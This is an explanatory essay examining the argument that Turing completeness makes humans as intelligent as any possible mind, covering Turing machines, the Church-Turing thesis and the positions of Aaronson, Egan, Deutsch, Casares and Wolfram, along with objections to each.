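# Are humans already as intelligent as anything can be? The argument from Turing completeness and its critics

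## What does the argument claim, and what is a Turing-complete system?

Proponents of the equivalence argument conclude that no mind, whether biological, alien or artificial, could be smarter than a human being in kind. They start from a discovery of the 1930s that a computing system with a fairly modest set of abilities can imitate every other computing system, given enough time and memory. A better design may make such a system faster or more efficient, but it doesn't expand what the system can eventually work out. Proponents hold that people are already systems of this kind, so another mind might think a million times faster than we do, or keep far more in view at once, but it could never do anything that we couldn't also do more slowly.

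The usual target is the idea of superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains, and in particular the thought that such a mind might stand to us as we stand to ants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the novelist Greg Egan and the physicist David Deutsch have all put forward some version of the argument, though they do not all go equally far. Set out in steps, it runs:

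1. Humans are Turing-complete. With enough time and memory, a person can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can.
2. All Turing-complete systems can compute the same functions.
3. An agent's intelligence is the range of what it can compute.
4. Therefore humans and all other Turing-complete agents differ only in time, resources and implementation, and no leap beyond human intelligence is possible.

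Here, a function is any rule that pairs each input with one output, such as a number with its square or a chess position with its best move. Computing a function means getting from any input to the right output in a finite number of steps.

### A machine that adds one

The English mathematician Alan Turing introduced the Turing machine in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The Entscheidungsproblem, or "decision problem", was David Hilbert's question of whether a general procedure could determine, for any formula in a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing needed an exact account of what a procedure is.

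Turing's answer was a simple imaginary machine with an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. It follows a finite table of rules. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a rule specifies what to write on the square, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

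Here is a complete table for a machine that adds one to a binary number. The machine starts on the leftmost digit in the state "seek", and □ stands for a blank square.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | □ | □ | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
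| carry | □ | 1 | none | stop |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary. The machine then goes through eight steps. Bold type marks the scanned square.

| Step | State | Tape before the step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seek | **1**011 | moves right |
| 2 | seek | 1**0**11 | moves right |
| 3 | seek | 10**1**1 | moves right |
| 4 | seek | 101**1** | moves right |
| 5 | seek | 1011**□** | moves left, changes to "carry" |
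| 6 | carry | 101**1** | writes 0, moves left |
| 7 | carry | 10**1**0 | writes 0, moves left |
| 8 | carry | 1**0**00 | writes 1, stops |

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The machine scans the same 1 at steps 4 and 6 but treats it differently because its state has changed in between. The state serves as the machine's short-term memory and the tape as its long-term memory. The last line of the table handles numbers such as 111, where the carry moves past the leftmost digit and needs a new square. With that line, the six rules work for binary numbers of any length.

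### The clerk behind the machine

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote for a living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, many thousands of people did this work in business, government and research, and Turing modelled his machine on such a clerk, working with a pencil and squared paper.

Turing reduced the clerk's work to simple elements. The paper can be a one-dimensional tape divided into squares, since the clerk can always do without the second dimension. He can distinguish only a finite number of symbols and take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. (Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.) The work involves only a finite number of "states of mind". Any complicated operation can be broken into small ones, which change a single symbol or shift the clerk's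 attention a limited distance along the tape. A machine with one state for each of the clerk's states of mind can therefore do his work. Turing also gave a version without states of mind, in which the clerk does only one step at a sitting and leaves himself a note on how to continue. The note and the symbols on the tape together determine the next step.

By this reasoning, the machine can do whatever the clerk can do by rote. Premise 1 of the equivalence argument needs the converse, that the clerk can do whatever the machine can. This is easy to show, because a table of rules is a list of instructions, and anybody who can read the six lines above can carry them out by hand. Casares (2015), in *Syntax Evolution*, a paper on the origins of human language, argues for premise 1 in the same way. People can follow any finite set of well-defined rules, so they are Turing-complete, provided they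 have as much external memory and time as the computation takes. No actual person has unlimited memory or time, but Casares treats these as limits on memory and time rather than on computing capacity.

### One machine that imitates all the others

The add-one machine can do only one thing. Another task needs another table, but not necessarily another machine, because Turing showed how to write any machine's table as a string of symbols that can go on a tape. His first example was a machine with four rules that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. In his code, the first rule (in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go to state 2) becomes 313325311, and the whole table becomes a single 47-digit number.

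He then designed a universal machine, a Turing machine that can imitate any other when its tape begins with a description of that other machine. The universal machine keeps a running record of the other machine's tape, state and position. It finds the rule in the description that fits the present state and symbol, updates the record as the rule requires, and repeats. Reproducing another machine's behaviour step by step from a description of it is called simulation. If the universal machine is given the six add-one rules in code, followed by 1011, it will arrive at 1100, though it will take far more than eight steps. Imitating a different machine requires a new description on the tape, which we would now call a program, but no change to the universal machine's own table.

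A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out, given enough time and memory, every computation a Turing machine can. Casares informally calls this "full programmability". The standard example is the universal Turing machine. Ordinary programming languages also qualify, ignoring the finite memory of the computers that run them, and Casares adds an ideal mathematician who never makes mistakes and never dies. A particular computation can be done by a machine built for it or by a program on a universal machine. The special machine may run faster and the program may be quicker to produce, but the result is the same.

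Premise 2 needs more than the definition of Turing completeness, which sets only a minimum. A Turing-complete system can run whatever a Turing machine can run, but a system that could do more would also count as Turing-complete. Two Turing-complete systems might therefore differ in what they can do. Premise 2 holds only if there is also a maximum, so that no system can do more than a Turing machine.

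### The ladder and its top rung

Some machines fall short of the maximum because they can't compute everything a Turing-complete system can. Theorists rank these machines by the kind of memory they have.

The finite automaton is the weakest of these machines, with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on. It can determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them each time it reads a 1. A fixed list of answers couldn't cover every string, because the list must end somewhere and strings can always be longer.

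A finite automaton cannot determine whether brackets balance when they may nest to any depth. An automaton with ten states that reads eleven opening brackets must be in some state twice, perhaps after the fourth bracket and again after the ninth. From then on, it will treat the two cases alike. If four closing brackets follow, it will accept both strings or reject both, although only the first is balanced. Adding states only increases the depth at which the automaton fails, and running it faster doesn't help.

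The next more powerful machine is the pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack, which is a pile of symbols that can grow to any height but from which the machine can remove only the top one. This lets it check whether brackets balance. It adds a symbol to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. The brackets balance if there is always a symbol to remove when one is needed and the stack is empty at the end. But a pushdown automaton cannot check that a string consists of some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, as in aaabbbccc. It can stack a symbol for each a and remove one for each b, but this empties the stack and leaves no record of the number to compare with the c's.

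A Turing machine can return to any square as often as it needs to. It sweeps along the tape crossing off one a, one b and one c, goes back to the start, and repeats until the letters run out, together or not. (This particular task doesn't require an unlimited tape. In the fuller ladder that Casares takes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, a machine with a bounded tape sits between the pushdown automaton and the Turing machine.)

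Each of these steps up the ladder is a difference in kind, so anyone who expects a mind qualitatively above ours might picture it on a higher rung. Proponents of the equivalence argument reply that, for step-by-step procedures, Turing completeness is the highest rung.

The obvious improvements to a Turing machine do not let it compute anything new. Turing addressed several himself, pointing out that a sequence of simple symbols can replace a new symbol, as two digits do in "17", and that writing more on the tape can replace more complicated states of mind. A second tape, or a scanner that jumps straight to any square, would save time, but a plain Turing machine can simulate both.

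Better evidence comes from people who defined calculation in other ways. The American logician Alonzo Church, working independently of Turing, defined it as a process of repeated substitution in formulas. Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand defined it through functions that refer back to their own earlier values. Others later used rules for rewriting strings, or idealised machines with numbered registers. These definitions look very different, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that every attempt at an exact analysis has picked out the same set of functions, the ones that Turing machines can compute.

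The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any step-by-step procedure can calculate. A step-by-step procedure here is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, to get the result in finitely many steps. Because this description is informal, logicians have usually thought that the thesis can't be proved. Turing wrote that all arguments for it must be "appeals to intuition". Saul Kripke and a few others have since argued that it can be proved, and hardly anyone doubts that it is true.

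In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) gives this thesis as the reason some experts regard the human level of intelligence as special. If people with unlimited resources can compute exactly what Turing machines can, then the human level coincides with a natural boundary in mathematics, which is a reason to think it significant that doesn't depend on vanity about our species.

Even a Turing machine cannot determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical device that could, called an accelerating Turing machine. It does its first step in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To find out whether a given machine stops, it writes 0 on an answer square, simulates that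 machine, and changes the 0 to 1 if the machine stops. After two moments, the square shows 1 if the machine stops and 0 if it runs forever.

Nobody has built such a device, and it would not contradict the Church–Turing thesis, which covers only what a human clerk could compute. Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can. He did not prove that it can imitate every possible machine, though philosophers have often said he did. To apply premise 2 to all possible minds, proponents therefore need the stronger claim that any possible mind is a physical system that a Turing machine can simulate. Deutsch proposed a physical principle of this sort in 1985. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he infers from it that aliens' computers could surpass ours only in speed and memory, unless quantum theory is wrong.

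### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak claim is that, given unlimited time and memory, humans could carry out any computation another mind carries out. It follows from premises 1 and 2 if the other mind works by computation. Suppose such a mind designs a new medicine in an afternoon. Its computation can be written as a table of rules, and a clerk who follows the table, with as much paper and as many millions of years as he needs, will end up with the same design.

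The strong claim is that humans are already maximally intelligent, so no leap in intelligence is possible. This conclusion needs premise 3, which identifies intelligence with the range of what an agent can compute, because premises 1 and 2 don't mention intelligence. Under premise 3, if the clerk and the other mind have the same range, they are equally intelligent, and if that range is the widest possible, nothing can be more intelligent than either. The difference between an afternoon and millions of years doesn't count. Someone who rejects premise 3 can accept everything about tapes, simulation and the ladder and still call the other mind far more intelligent than the clerk, on the ground that intelligence includes how quickly a mind gets its results, or how few resources it uses.

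Casares makes a link like the one in premise 3, though as part of a theory about language. He equates problem solving with computing and infers that maximum computing power is also maximum problem-solving power. *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)*, a blog post, accepts that brains and neural networks are at least approximately Turing-complete, and takes Turing completeness to be "the ceiling". But it defines general intelligence as efficiently solving enough of the computable problems, and by that definition two Turing-complete systems can differ greatly in general intelligence.

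The two claims are easy to confuse because the conclusion in line 4 contains them both. It restates the weak claim, that Turing-complete agents differ in what they can compute only through time, resources and implementation, and adds the strong claim that no leap is possible. In an essay on whether humans are Turing machines, niplav (2024) observes that many people who assert that they are retreat, when questioned, to the position that a human could in principle execute any algorithm with enough time, pen and paper. niplav thinks this position is probably true, provided the universe has no limit on the computation it can hold, but doubts that it is very useful.

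## Who has argued this, and how far did each go?

Most of the argument's proponents defend a claim between the weak and strong ones. They say that a person could come to understand whatever another mind understands, not just carry out its computations by rote, but they don't always add that the two minds are equally intelligent. Aaronson and Egan go about this far. Deutsch turns this position into a general doctrine about explanation and comes close to the strong claim.

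### Following a faster mind

In the blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by about 2045 people would upload their brains to computers and live forever. Most of the post is about timing. Aaronson thought Kurzweil's future was compatible with the laws of physics, but he guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. He had real trouble with only one idea, that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs.

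Aaronson compares minds to computers. Computational power has a ceiling, though somebody who has just learned how far Turing machines surpass finite automata might expect other machines to surpass Turing machines by as much. He thinks minds have a similar limit. People who thought 10,000 times faster than we do would be impressive, but we could still understand their history by playing it in "extreme slow motion".

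Following one day of such a mind's thinking would take ten thousand days, or about 27 years, so someone who spent eighty years at it would get through about three days. This is consistent with Aaronson's claim, which is only that we could understand everything in those three days. He never says that we are as intelligent as the fast thinker. But his analogy shows only that one ladder has a top rung, so we can't assume that every ladder goes on forever. To show that minds stand on the same ladder as machines, he would need something like premise 3.

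Egan expressed a similar view in an interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford for the magazine *Aurealis* (2009). Blackford asked him about Freud's claim that science had humbled humanity three times, when Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that we are animals, and Freud himself showed that we don't control our own minds. Egan replied that the humbling has a limit. He believes humans have passed a threshold and are now, in one sense, the equals of any creature that can reason abstractly.

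He illustrated this with two of his own computers, saying he could program his 1988 Amiga 500 to do anything his 2008 iMac did if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something broadly similar holds for minds. Aliens with a billion-year-old culture would have plenty to tell us, but with enough patience, "and a very large notebook", we could understand what they told us.

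Egan's claim is modest. He only suspects that it is true, and it concerns our ability to follow what the aliens have discovered and explained to us. He also grants that the Amiga can't match the iMac at responding to outside events in real time, but he doesn't extend this exception to minds. If we do, it covers negotiations, battles and stock markets, where an answer that arrives a year late is useless.

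Egan explains his optimism elsewhere in the interview. He says that scientists working with "advanced" concepts mostly perform fairly simple manipulations of unfamiliar ideas, and that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics of general relativity. If hard ideas break down into easy steps, a patient learner can take the steps one at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, objects that the learner might perform every step and still not understand the whole.

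Readers made related objections when Blackford quoted the passage on his blog, in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). One granted that he, Einstein and the alien might all be Turing machines, but wondered how much this mattered, since he thought intelligence has more to do with what a brain is running than with the brain itself. The chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, yet Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger, enough to expect about ten points from every eleven games against Chessmaster. Another reader pointed out that earthworms have neurons too, so by the same reasoning they should be able to understand us.

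A third reader argued that a mind must hold enough of a complex relationship in working memory at once to grasp it. Egan's notebook would only partly solve this problem, because it would preserve everything the aliens said, but a human would still have to take it in a page at a time.

### From computing anything to explaining anything

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, defends explanatory universality, the claim that humans can come to understand anything that can be understood. He went through the steps of his argument in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, starting with what it would mean for an AI to be "fundamentally" more intelligent than a human. He considers two minds equal in this respect if they are capable, in principle, of all the same types of cognition, including science, art, falling in love, and being good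 or evil. The rest of his argument has two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

He begins the hardware part with the premise that our brains are Turing-complete, so only speed and memory limit the programs we can run. He acknowledges that these limits matter. The travelling salesman problem, for instance, asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and for many lists we couldn't find the answer within the age of the universe. But he says we can add speed and memory from outside. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use that computer, or its technology, to think just as fast.

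Deutsch then considers whether some minds might have special hardware that we lack. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that, just as apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, we may be unable to comprehend some concepts that extraterrestrials can, because their brains are suited to them. Some people likewise say that an AI could never feel love. Deutsch replies that a special part of a brain can affect the rest only by sending electrical signals and altering the concentrations of chemicals. An artificial device could work out and produce the same signals and chemical changes, and the rest of the brain would be affected in the same way. Somebody born without the part for love, or for mathematical insight, could therefore gain the ability by having the device fitted. This argument relies on his principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process.

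Deutsch needs a separate argument that no concept is beyond us, because universal hardware doesn't guarantee it. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it may contain no program for learning physics and no means of writing one. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he says that if extra speed and memory wouldn't enable us to understand something, then claiming that we can't understand it amounts to saying that the world is not explicable. He compares this claim to an appeal to the supernatural and says we have no more reason to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain than in the Greek gods.

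In the interview, Deutsch presents this as a rule for judging theories. Anyone can claim that a problem is beyond human understanding. Anyone can also claim that a robot reciting a prepared script replaced Patel a minute earlier, and no experiment short of examining him would refute that. Deutsch thinks a supposed limit deserves belief only if somebody can explain why it exists. Some limits meet this standard, and his example is mathematical propositions that no procedure can decide. Even these would not necessarily stop us from understanding the world. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function, we couldn't calculate all its values, so some predictions would be impossible. But we could still write the function into the law and study its properties.

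Deutsch acknowledges that his theory is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong. His rule is a good reason not to believe in any particular incomprehensible thing, because nobody can say what it is or why we couldn't understand it, but it is a weaker reason to believe that no such things exist. If our understanding did have a limit, we might be unable to understand the explanation for it. The limit also wouldn't make the world inexplicable or involve anything supernatural if some other mind could explain what we couldn't. The comparison with the Greek gods works only if humans can understand everything that can be explained, which is what Deutsch set out to show.

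Patel objects that people seem to differ in what they can understand. He cites an American literacy survey in which 21–24% of respondents fell into the lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replies that brain damage can prevent a person from learning such things, but that a difficulty shared by so many people must lie in their software. He compares them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. He says that when his relatives had to migrate a couple of generations ago, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone from a culture without much logic or mathematics would have more to learn than a language, but Deutsch thinks they could learn that too.

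Patel then brings up identical twins who grew up in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which he says is what you would expect from one person taking the test on two different days. Deutsch suggests that twins may share some other trait, perhaps in their appearance, that leads parents to treat them alike. He adds that software can be genetic, so it can be there from the beginning and still change. Patel finds it strange that a trait no researcher has identified would affect parents so reliably. Patel's argument is stronger, because although Deutsch shows that the twin data don't strictly prove a difference in hardware, he has no evidence for the trait he proposes.

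Explanatory universality could be true even if Patel is right about the twins. Inherited differences in speed or memory would slow some people's learning without putting any idea permanently out of their reach. A counterexample would have to be a person with an undamaged brain who had unlimited time, help and motivation and still couldn't understand something that others did. Nobody can run that test, so the doctrine can't be refuted, but it also has little direct support.

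Deutsch concludes that humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI capable of the full range of human cognition) have the same range. This is close to the strong claim, because it leaves no room for a mind above ours in kind. But he is comparing the AI with humans who have added as much speed and memory as it has. An unassisted human could still fall far behind, and Patel doubts that we could expand our brains so easily. Deutsch also says that unlimited horizons don't guarantee that we will make progress, or that we won't start to decline tomorrow.

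### Different thresholds

These authors agree that humans have passed a threshold beyond which there is no higher kind of mind, but disagree about what the threshold is. Casares says that it is Turing completeness and that humans are the only species to have reached it.

Casares bases an evolutionary account on his view that computing is problem solving. He calls a way of solving problems a "resolution", to distinguish it from a solution. Other animals have only the resolutions built into their bodies and brains, and a species can acquire new ones only through genetic change. A Turing-complete individual can represent any resolution in her language and try it out, so she can acquire new ones by changing her software rather than her genes. Casares calls the point at which a lineage becomes Turing complete an "evolutionary singularity" and expects the archaeological record to show an explosion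 of new tools soon afterwards. In his account, no further threshold of this kind exists because Turing completeness is the highest level of computing power.

As a statement about problem-solving power, this is the strong claim. But Casares points out that a full problem solver, like any Turing-complete device, can get stuck in an endless loop, so it won't solve every problem it meets. It can represent and carry out every method but may not think of the right one, so two full problem solvers could differ as much as a great mathematician and a hopeless one.

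Deutsch argues that software determines whether a mind crosses the threshold. He tells Patel that an ape's brain could run a human mind, despite its smaller memory, if someone changed its neurons in the right way. When Patel mentions a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, Deutsch attributes this to a sophisticated program in the cat's genes rather than to creativity. He says that telling a story or forming an explanation does require creativity, and that only humans do those things.

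If Deutsch is right about apes, then Turing-complete hardware isn't what makes humans special, and he and Casares can't both be right about where the threshold lies. In that case, premises 1 and 2 also can't establish Deutsch's conclusion, because they apply to ape brains as much as to ours. The whole difference would come from the software, and his case that our software has no limits depends on the rule about unexplained limits.

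Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist who created the program Mathematica, proposed the Principle of Computational Equivalence in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). It says that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, including brains, turbulent fluids and some very short computer programs. This makes it an awkward basis for the strong claim, because if it showed that no superintelligence could surpass us, it would also show that we don't surpass a turbulent fluid.

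Wolfram accepts that computation has a common ceiling, but he treats it as an open question whether bigger brains would have abilities we would struggle to imagine. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), he observes that our brains are large enough for a language that builds new meanings by combining words, while a cat's brain apparently isn't, and he asks what might become possible with a thousand times as many neurons as we have.

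Online forums about AI have produced further versions, in which the threshold is a general ability to learn. In one of these, the average person is closer in kind to the best mind that physics allows than to a honeybee. When a concept is too large for our working memory, we can use paper or a computer, so a concept that no human could ever grasp is probably one that nothing could grasp. Critics reply that an ant's nervous system may be a universal computer too. The defence is that nobody can teach an ant to operate a universal machine, whereas humans invented the idea, so the ant may have universal hardware but it lacks our software. (James Miles argues for a human ceiling on evolutionary grounds instead.)

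Defenders of this version have narrowed their claim in response to criticism. They now accept that an AI might think far faster than we do, have far more working memory, follow many lines of thought at once, master millions of subjects, and use abstractions too large for a human mind. But they still hold that there seems to be nothing useful a superintelligence could do that human civilisation as a whole could not also do within the lifetime of the universe. They contrast this with chimpanzees, who will never build a rocket, however long they try.

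The deadline changes the argument, because computability theory establishes only that a computation will finish eventually, which may be long after the last star has burned out. Whether our civilisation could finish in time depends on how hard the useful problems are and how good our methods are, and premises 1 and 2 don't cover either.

Some defenders add that extra speed will be less useful than people expect, because many problems require a search that grows exponentially. If every step of a plan offers ten options, a machine that searches a million times faster can look only six steps further ahead. This is a serious point about difficult searches, but it assumes the faster machine is no better at choosing which options to consider.

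### Does the argument make AI less dangerous?

Egan is sceptical about superintelligent AI, but not because of his argument about minds. In the *Aurealis* interview, he discusses people who expect someone to write a "seed AI", a program that rewrites itself to become cleverer, and so better at rewriting itself, until it is effectively omnipotent. He grants that this doesn't obviously violate the laws of physics or logic, but says that those who consider it overwhelmingly likely are "waving their hands at close to the speed of light". He doesn't doubt that machines could have minds, and in Marisa O'Keeffe's interview with him (1998) he was fairly sure that conscious software would exist within his lifetime.

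In December 2017, Aaronson wrote in *Quickies* that his views on AI risk had "evolved". A decade earlier, he said, it had been far from obvious that existing methods, with faster computers and more data, would work so well on so many problems. Those methods had since produced a program that beat all humans at Go without learning from any human games, and many of the AI researchers he trusted most had begun to think that they should worry. He now found it plausible that, if civilisation survived the next century, people would face intelligences greater than ours and would have to ask whether these would have more regard for us than we have for chimpanzees.

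In the same post, Aaronson criticises an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued that an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement by AI, is impossible. Chollet relied partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no method does better than brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. Aaronson thinks the theorem is no use for working out the limits of AI. He adds that Chollet comes nowhere near meeting computer science's standard for proving something impossible. The same caution applies to the 2008 argument, which relies on an analogy to get from a theorem about what universal machines can simulate to a claim about what minds can understand.

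Aaronson went further in 2022, in a debate with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker that he published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker calls superintelligence an incoherent idea because he thinks there is no single scale of intelligence to extend upwards. He doesn't argue that humans have reached a ceiling. Psychologists measure general intelligence, or *g*, which is a statistical summary of how people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But Pinker compares *g* to an overall rating for cars. A car with a powerful engine will probably have a good sound system too, but that doesn't explain how engines work or how to build a "supervehicle". He thinks "superintelligence" is like "superpower". Some machines fly and others detect X-rays, but they use different technologies, and there is no general power that Superman has and they partly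 share.

Aaronson answers that an idea is coherent if we could recognise an example of it. He says he would recognise a being that exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight, not "mere memory or calculation speed", by as much as von Neumann exceeded the average person. He sees little reason to think such a being is physically impossible. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a tight energy budget all limited the size of the human brain, and it didn't evolve to do algebraic number theory.

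In 2008, Aaronson imagined a superior mind as a human sped up 10,000 times. By 2022, he allowed that a mind could be superior in more than speed and memory. The two views are compatible, since we might still be able to follow such a mind's reasoning line by line, in slow motion. But the later view contradicts the strong claim. Aaronson can still hold that there is a ceiling on computation while accepting that something could be far more intelligent than we are.

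The table shows how much each author concedes. "Closed concepts" are those that some other mind could understand and no human ever could.

| | Faster minds | Better memory | Closed concepts | Danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2008 | Yes, perhaps 10,000 times faster | Not part of the argument | No | Not a present worry |
| Aaronson, 2017–2022 | Yes | Yes | Leaves room for superior insight | Plausible enough to take seriously |
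| Egan | Yes | Yes | Doubts that there are any | Thinks the case for runaway AI is weak |
| Deutsch | Yes, but we can add the same speed | Yes, but we can add the same memory | No | Not part of the argument |
| Casares | Yes, for machines built for one task | Treats extra memory as external | No method is beyond us | Not part of the argument |
| Wolfram | Yes | Yes | Open question | Not part of the argument |
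| Forum versions | Yes, by a huge factor | Yes, by a huge factor | None, given enough time and technology | Less than many people fear |

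## Are humans Turing-complete, and is that unusual?

Humans are not literally Turing-complete, though most of these authors assume they are. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, while a brain can store only a finite amount of information. If a brain can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states, it is a finite automaton, the weakest kind of machine in the Chomsky hierarchy, and it cannot check whether brackets match when they are nested deeply enough.

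### Finite brains and unlimited paper

The same is true of every computer ever built. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits, so its memory can be in 2^128,000,000,000 different states, a number with more than 38 billion digits. Because that number is finite, a laptop that runs long enough without new input must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. A Turing machine can run forever without repeating itself because it always has fresh tape to write on.

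The usual fix is to supply more memory on demand. A Turing machine never uses an infinite amount of tape. It moves at most one square per step, so after a million steps it has visited at most a million and one squares. It only needs more tape whenever it reaches the end. A laptop meets this condition if somebody keeps bringing new disks, and a clerk meets it if somebody keeps bringing notebooks. The clerk doesn't have to remember where he wrote things, because the next square is always beside the current one, and at worst he has to turn a page.

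In a finite universe the notebooks would eventually run out, but so would the memory of an alien or an AI. Finite memory is therefore a poor objection to an argument that compares minds with each other. But adding notebooks does change what premise 1 is about. The person and the paper together are Turing-complete, and the paper supplies the expandable memory that a finite automaton lacks.

### What "humans are Turing-complete" can mean

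On the least demanding reading, a person can follow a universal machine's rules by hand. This is easy to grant. Neary and Woods published a universal machine in 2009 with only fifteen states and two symbols, so its table has thirty entries, and anyone who can follow the add-one table can follow this one too. (Perhaps a trained chimpanzee could as well.)

A more ambitious reading is that the mind's own basic operations are universal. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, defend this view against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that nearly all our concepts are innate, even CARBURETOR. Fodor thought people could learn a concept only by testing hypotheses about it, which they couldn't state without already having the concept. Rule and Piantadosi reply that if concepts are computations and the mind's operations are universal, then some combination of those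 operations expresses every possible concept, so learning a concept can't add expressive power. They stress that they mean there is no theoretical limit on the computations a mind can run as part of its own thinking, not just that people can follow rules mechanically.

One of their reasons is that people master Turing-complete systems, such as programming languages, and reason about how these behave. They say that people provably couldn't do this without being universal themselves. This claim is too strong, because the part of a Turing machine that follows the rules is a finite automaton and the tape provides the memory, so running a universal machine on paper reveals little about what is happening in somebody's head. Reasoning about such machines is better evidence, but all the reasoning anyone has ever completed was finite, and a large enough finite system could have produced it. Their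 hypothesis may well be true, but it is hard to see what behaviour could prove it.

Rule and Piantadosi also consider minds with limited resources. Suppose a mind can combine no more than five symbols at once. It can't form a concept that takes six until it groups three of the symbols into a "chunk" with its own name, does the same with the other three, and combines the two names. Egan's patient reader could work up to the aliens' ideas in the same way. But two minds with the same universal operations can still differ in what they can think at a given moment, depending on how much they can hold at once and which chunks they have already built.

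Other people who call humans Turing-complete mean that we can describe algorithms. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, observe that humans can think and talk about algorithms without obvious limits, though they may need pencil and paper to apply them. They infer from our ability to describe Turing-complete systems that we are, for practical purposes, Turing-complete. But a printer can print the rules of a universal machine, so the inference works only if the person can also carry out the rules, as the clerk does.

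The weak claim requires only that a person can follow rules as the clerk does, so it is secure on this point. Aaronson, Egan and Deutsch make a stronger claim, that we could understand another mind's ideas. Following a table of rules isn't enough for that, because somebody can do it without any notion of what the table computes. They need something closer to Rule and Piantadosi's version, in which we can build the other mind's concepts out of our own mental operations. There is much less evidence that we can do this.

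### A million steps without a mistake

Real clerks make mistakes and die, and a single wrong symbol can ruin everything that follows it. Suppose a clerk gets one step in 10,000 wrong, a low rate for dull work. His chance of getting a million steps right in a row is 0.9999^1,000,000, or about e^−100. This is roughly 4 in 10^44, about the chance of tossing 144 heads in a row. Yet a million steps is a short computation for a laptop, which can do that many simple operations in about a thousandth of a second.

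Checking solves most of the problem. If the clerk does every step twice and starts the step again whenever the results differ, an error survives only if he makes the same mistake both times. The chance of this is at most one in 100 million per step, or about 1% over the whole computation, and he will have to redo only about 200 steps. If he requires three matching results, the overall risk falls to about one in a million. Each further repetition divides the risk by 10,000, so even a much longer computation needs only a little more checking. With four matching results, he could complete a trillion steps with a one in 10,000 risk of an undetected error.

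These figures apply only if the mistakes are independent. A clerk who has misunderstood a rule will get it wrong every time, so it would be better for someone else to check the work.

Other people can also make up for one person's limited lifespan. Someone working at one step per second, without sleep, would complete about 2.5 billion steps in eighty years. But a dying clerk can leave his notebooks to a successor, with the same kind of note that Turing's clerk left himself between sittings. The Turing-complete system is then less a person than an institution with a large supply of paper, but its members are all human, so proponents can fairly say that humans are doing the work.

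### Rule 110, the Game of Life and language models

If universality puts humans at the highest level of intelligence, it also puts some very simple systems there. Rule 110 is a procedure for rewriting a row of 0s and 1s. At each step, a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and everything else stays the same. If the row starts with a single 1 and 0s on both sides, the five digits ending at that 1's position change from 00001 to 00011, 00111, 01101 and then 11111 over four steps. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this procedure is Turing-complete. Certain patterns travel along the row and change in predictable ways when they collide. By choosing the starting row, a programmer can make the collisions carry out any computation.

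The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life uses a grid of squares, each either live or dead. At each step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead square comes to life if exactly three are, and every other square dies or stays dead. One five-square pattern, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid, so a stream of gliders can carry a message, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0.

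Suppose a steady stream of gliders crosses the message at right angles, timed so that colliding gliders destroy each other. A glider in the steady stream gets through only where the message has a gap, so the stream that emerges carries the message with its 1s and 0s reversed. This is a NOT gate, one of the basic components of a computer. Enthusiasts have built the other components too, including memory, and assembled them into working Turing machines.

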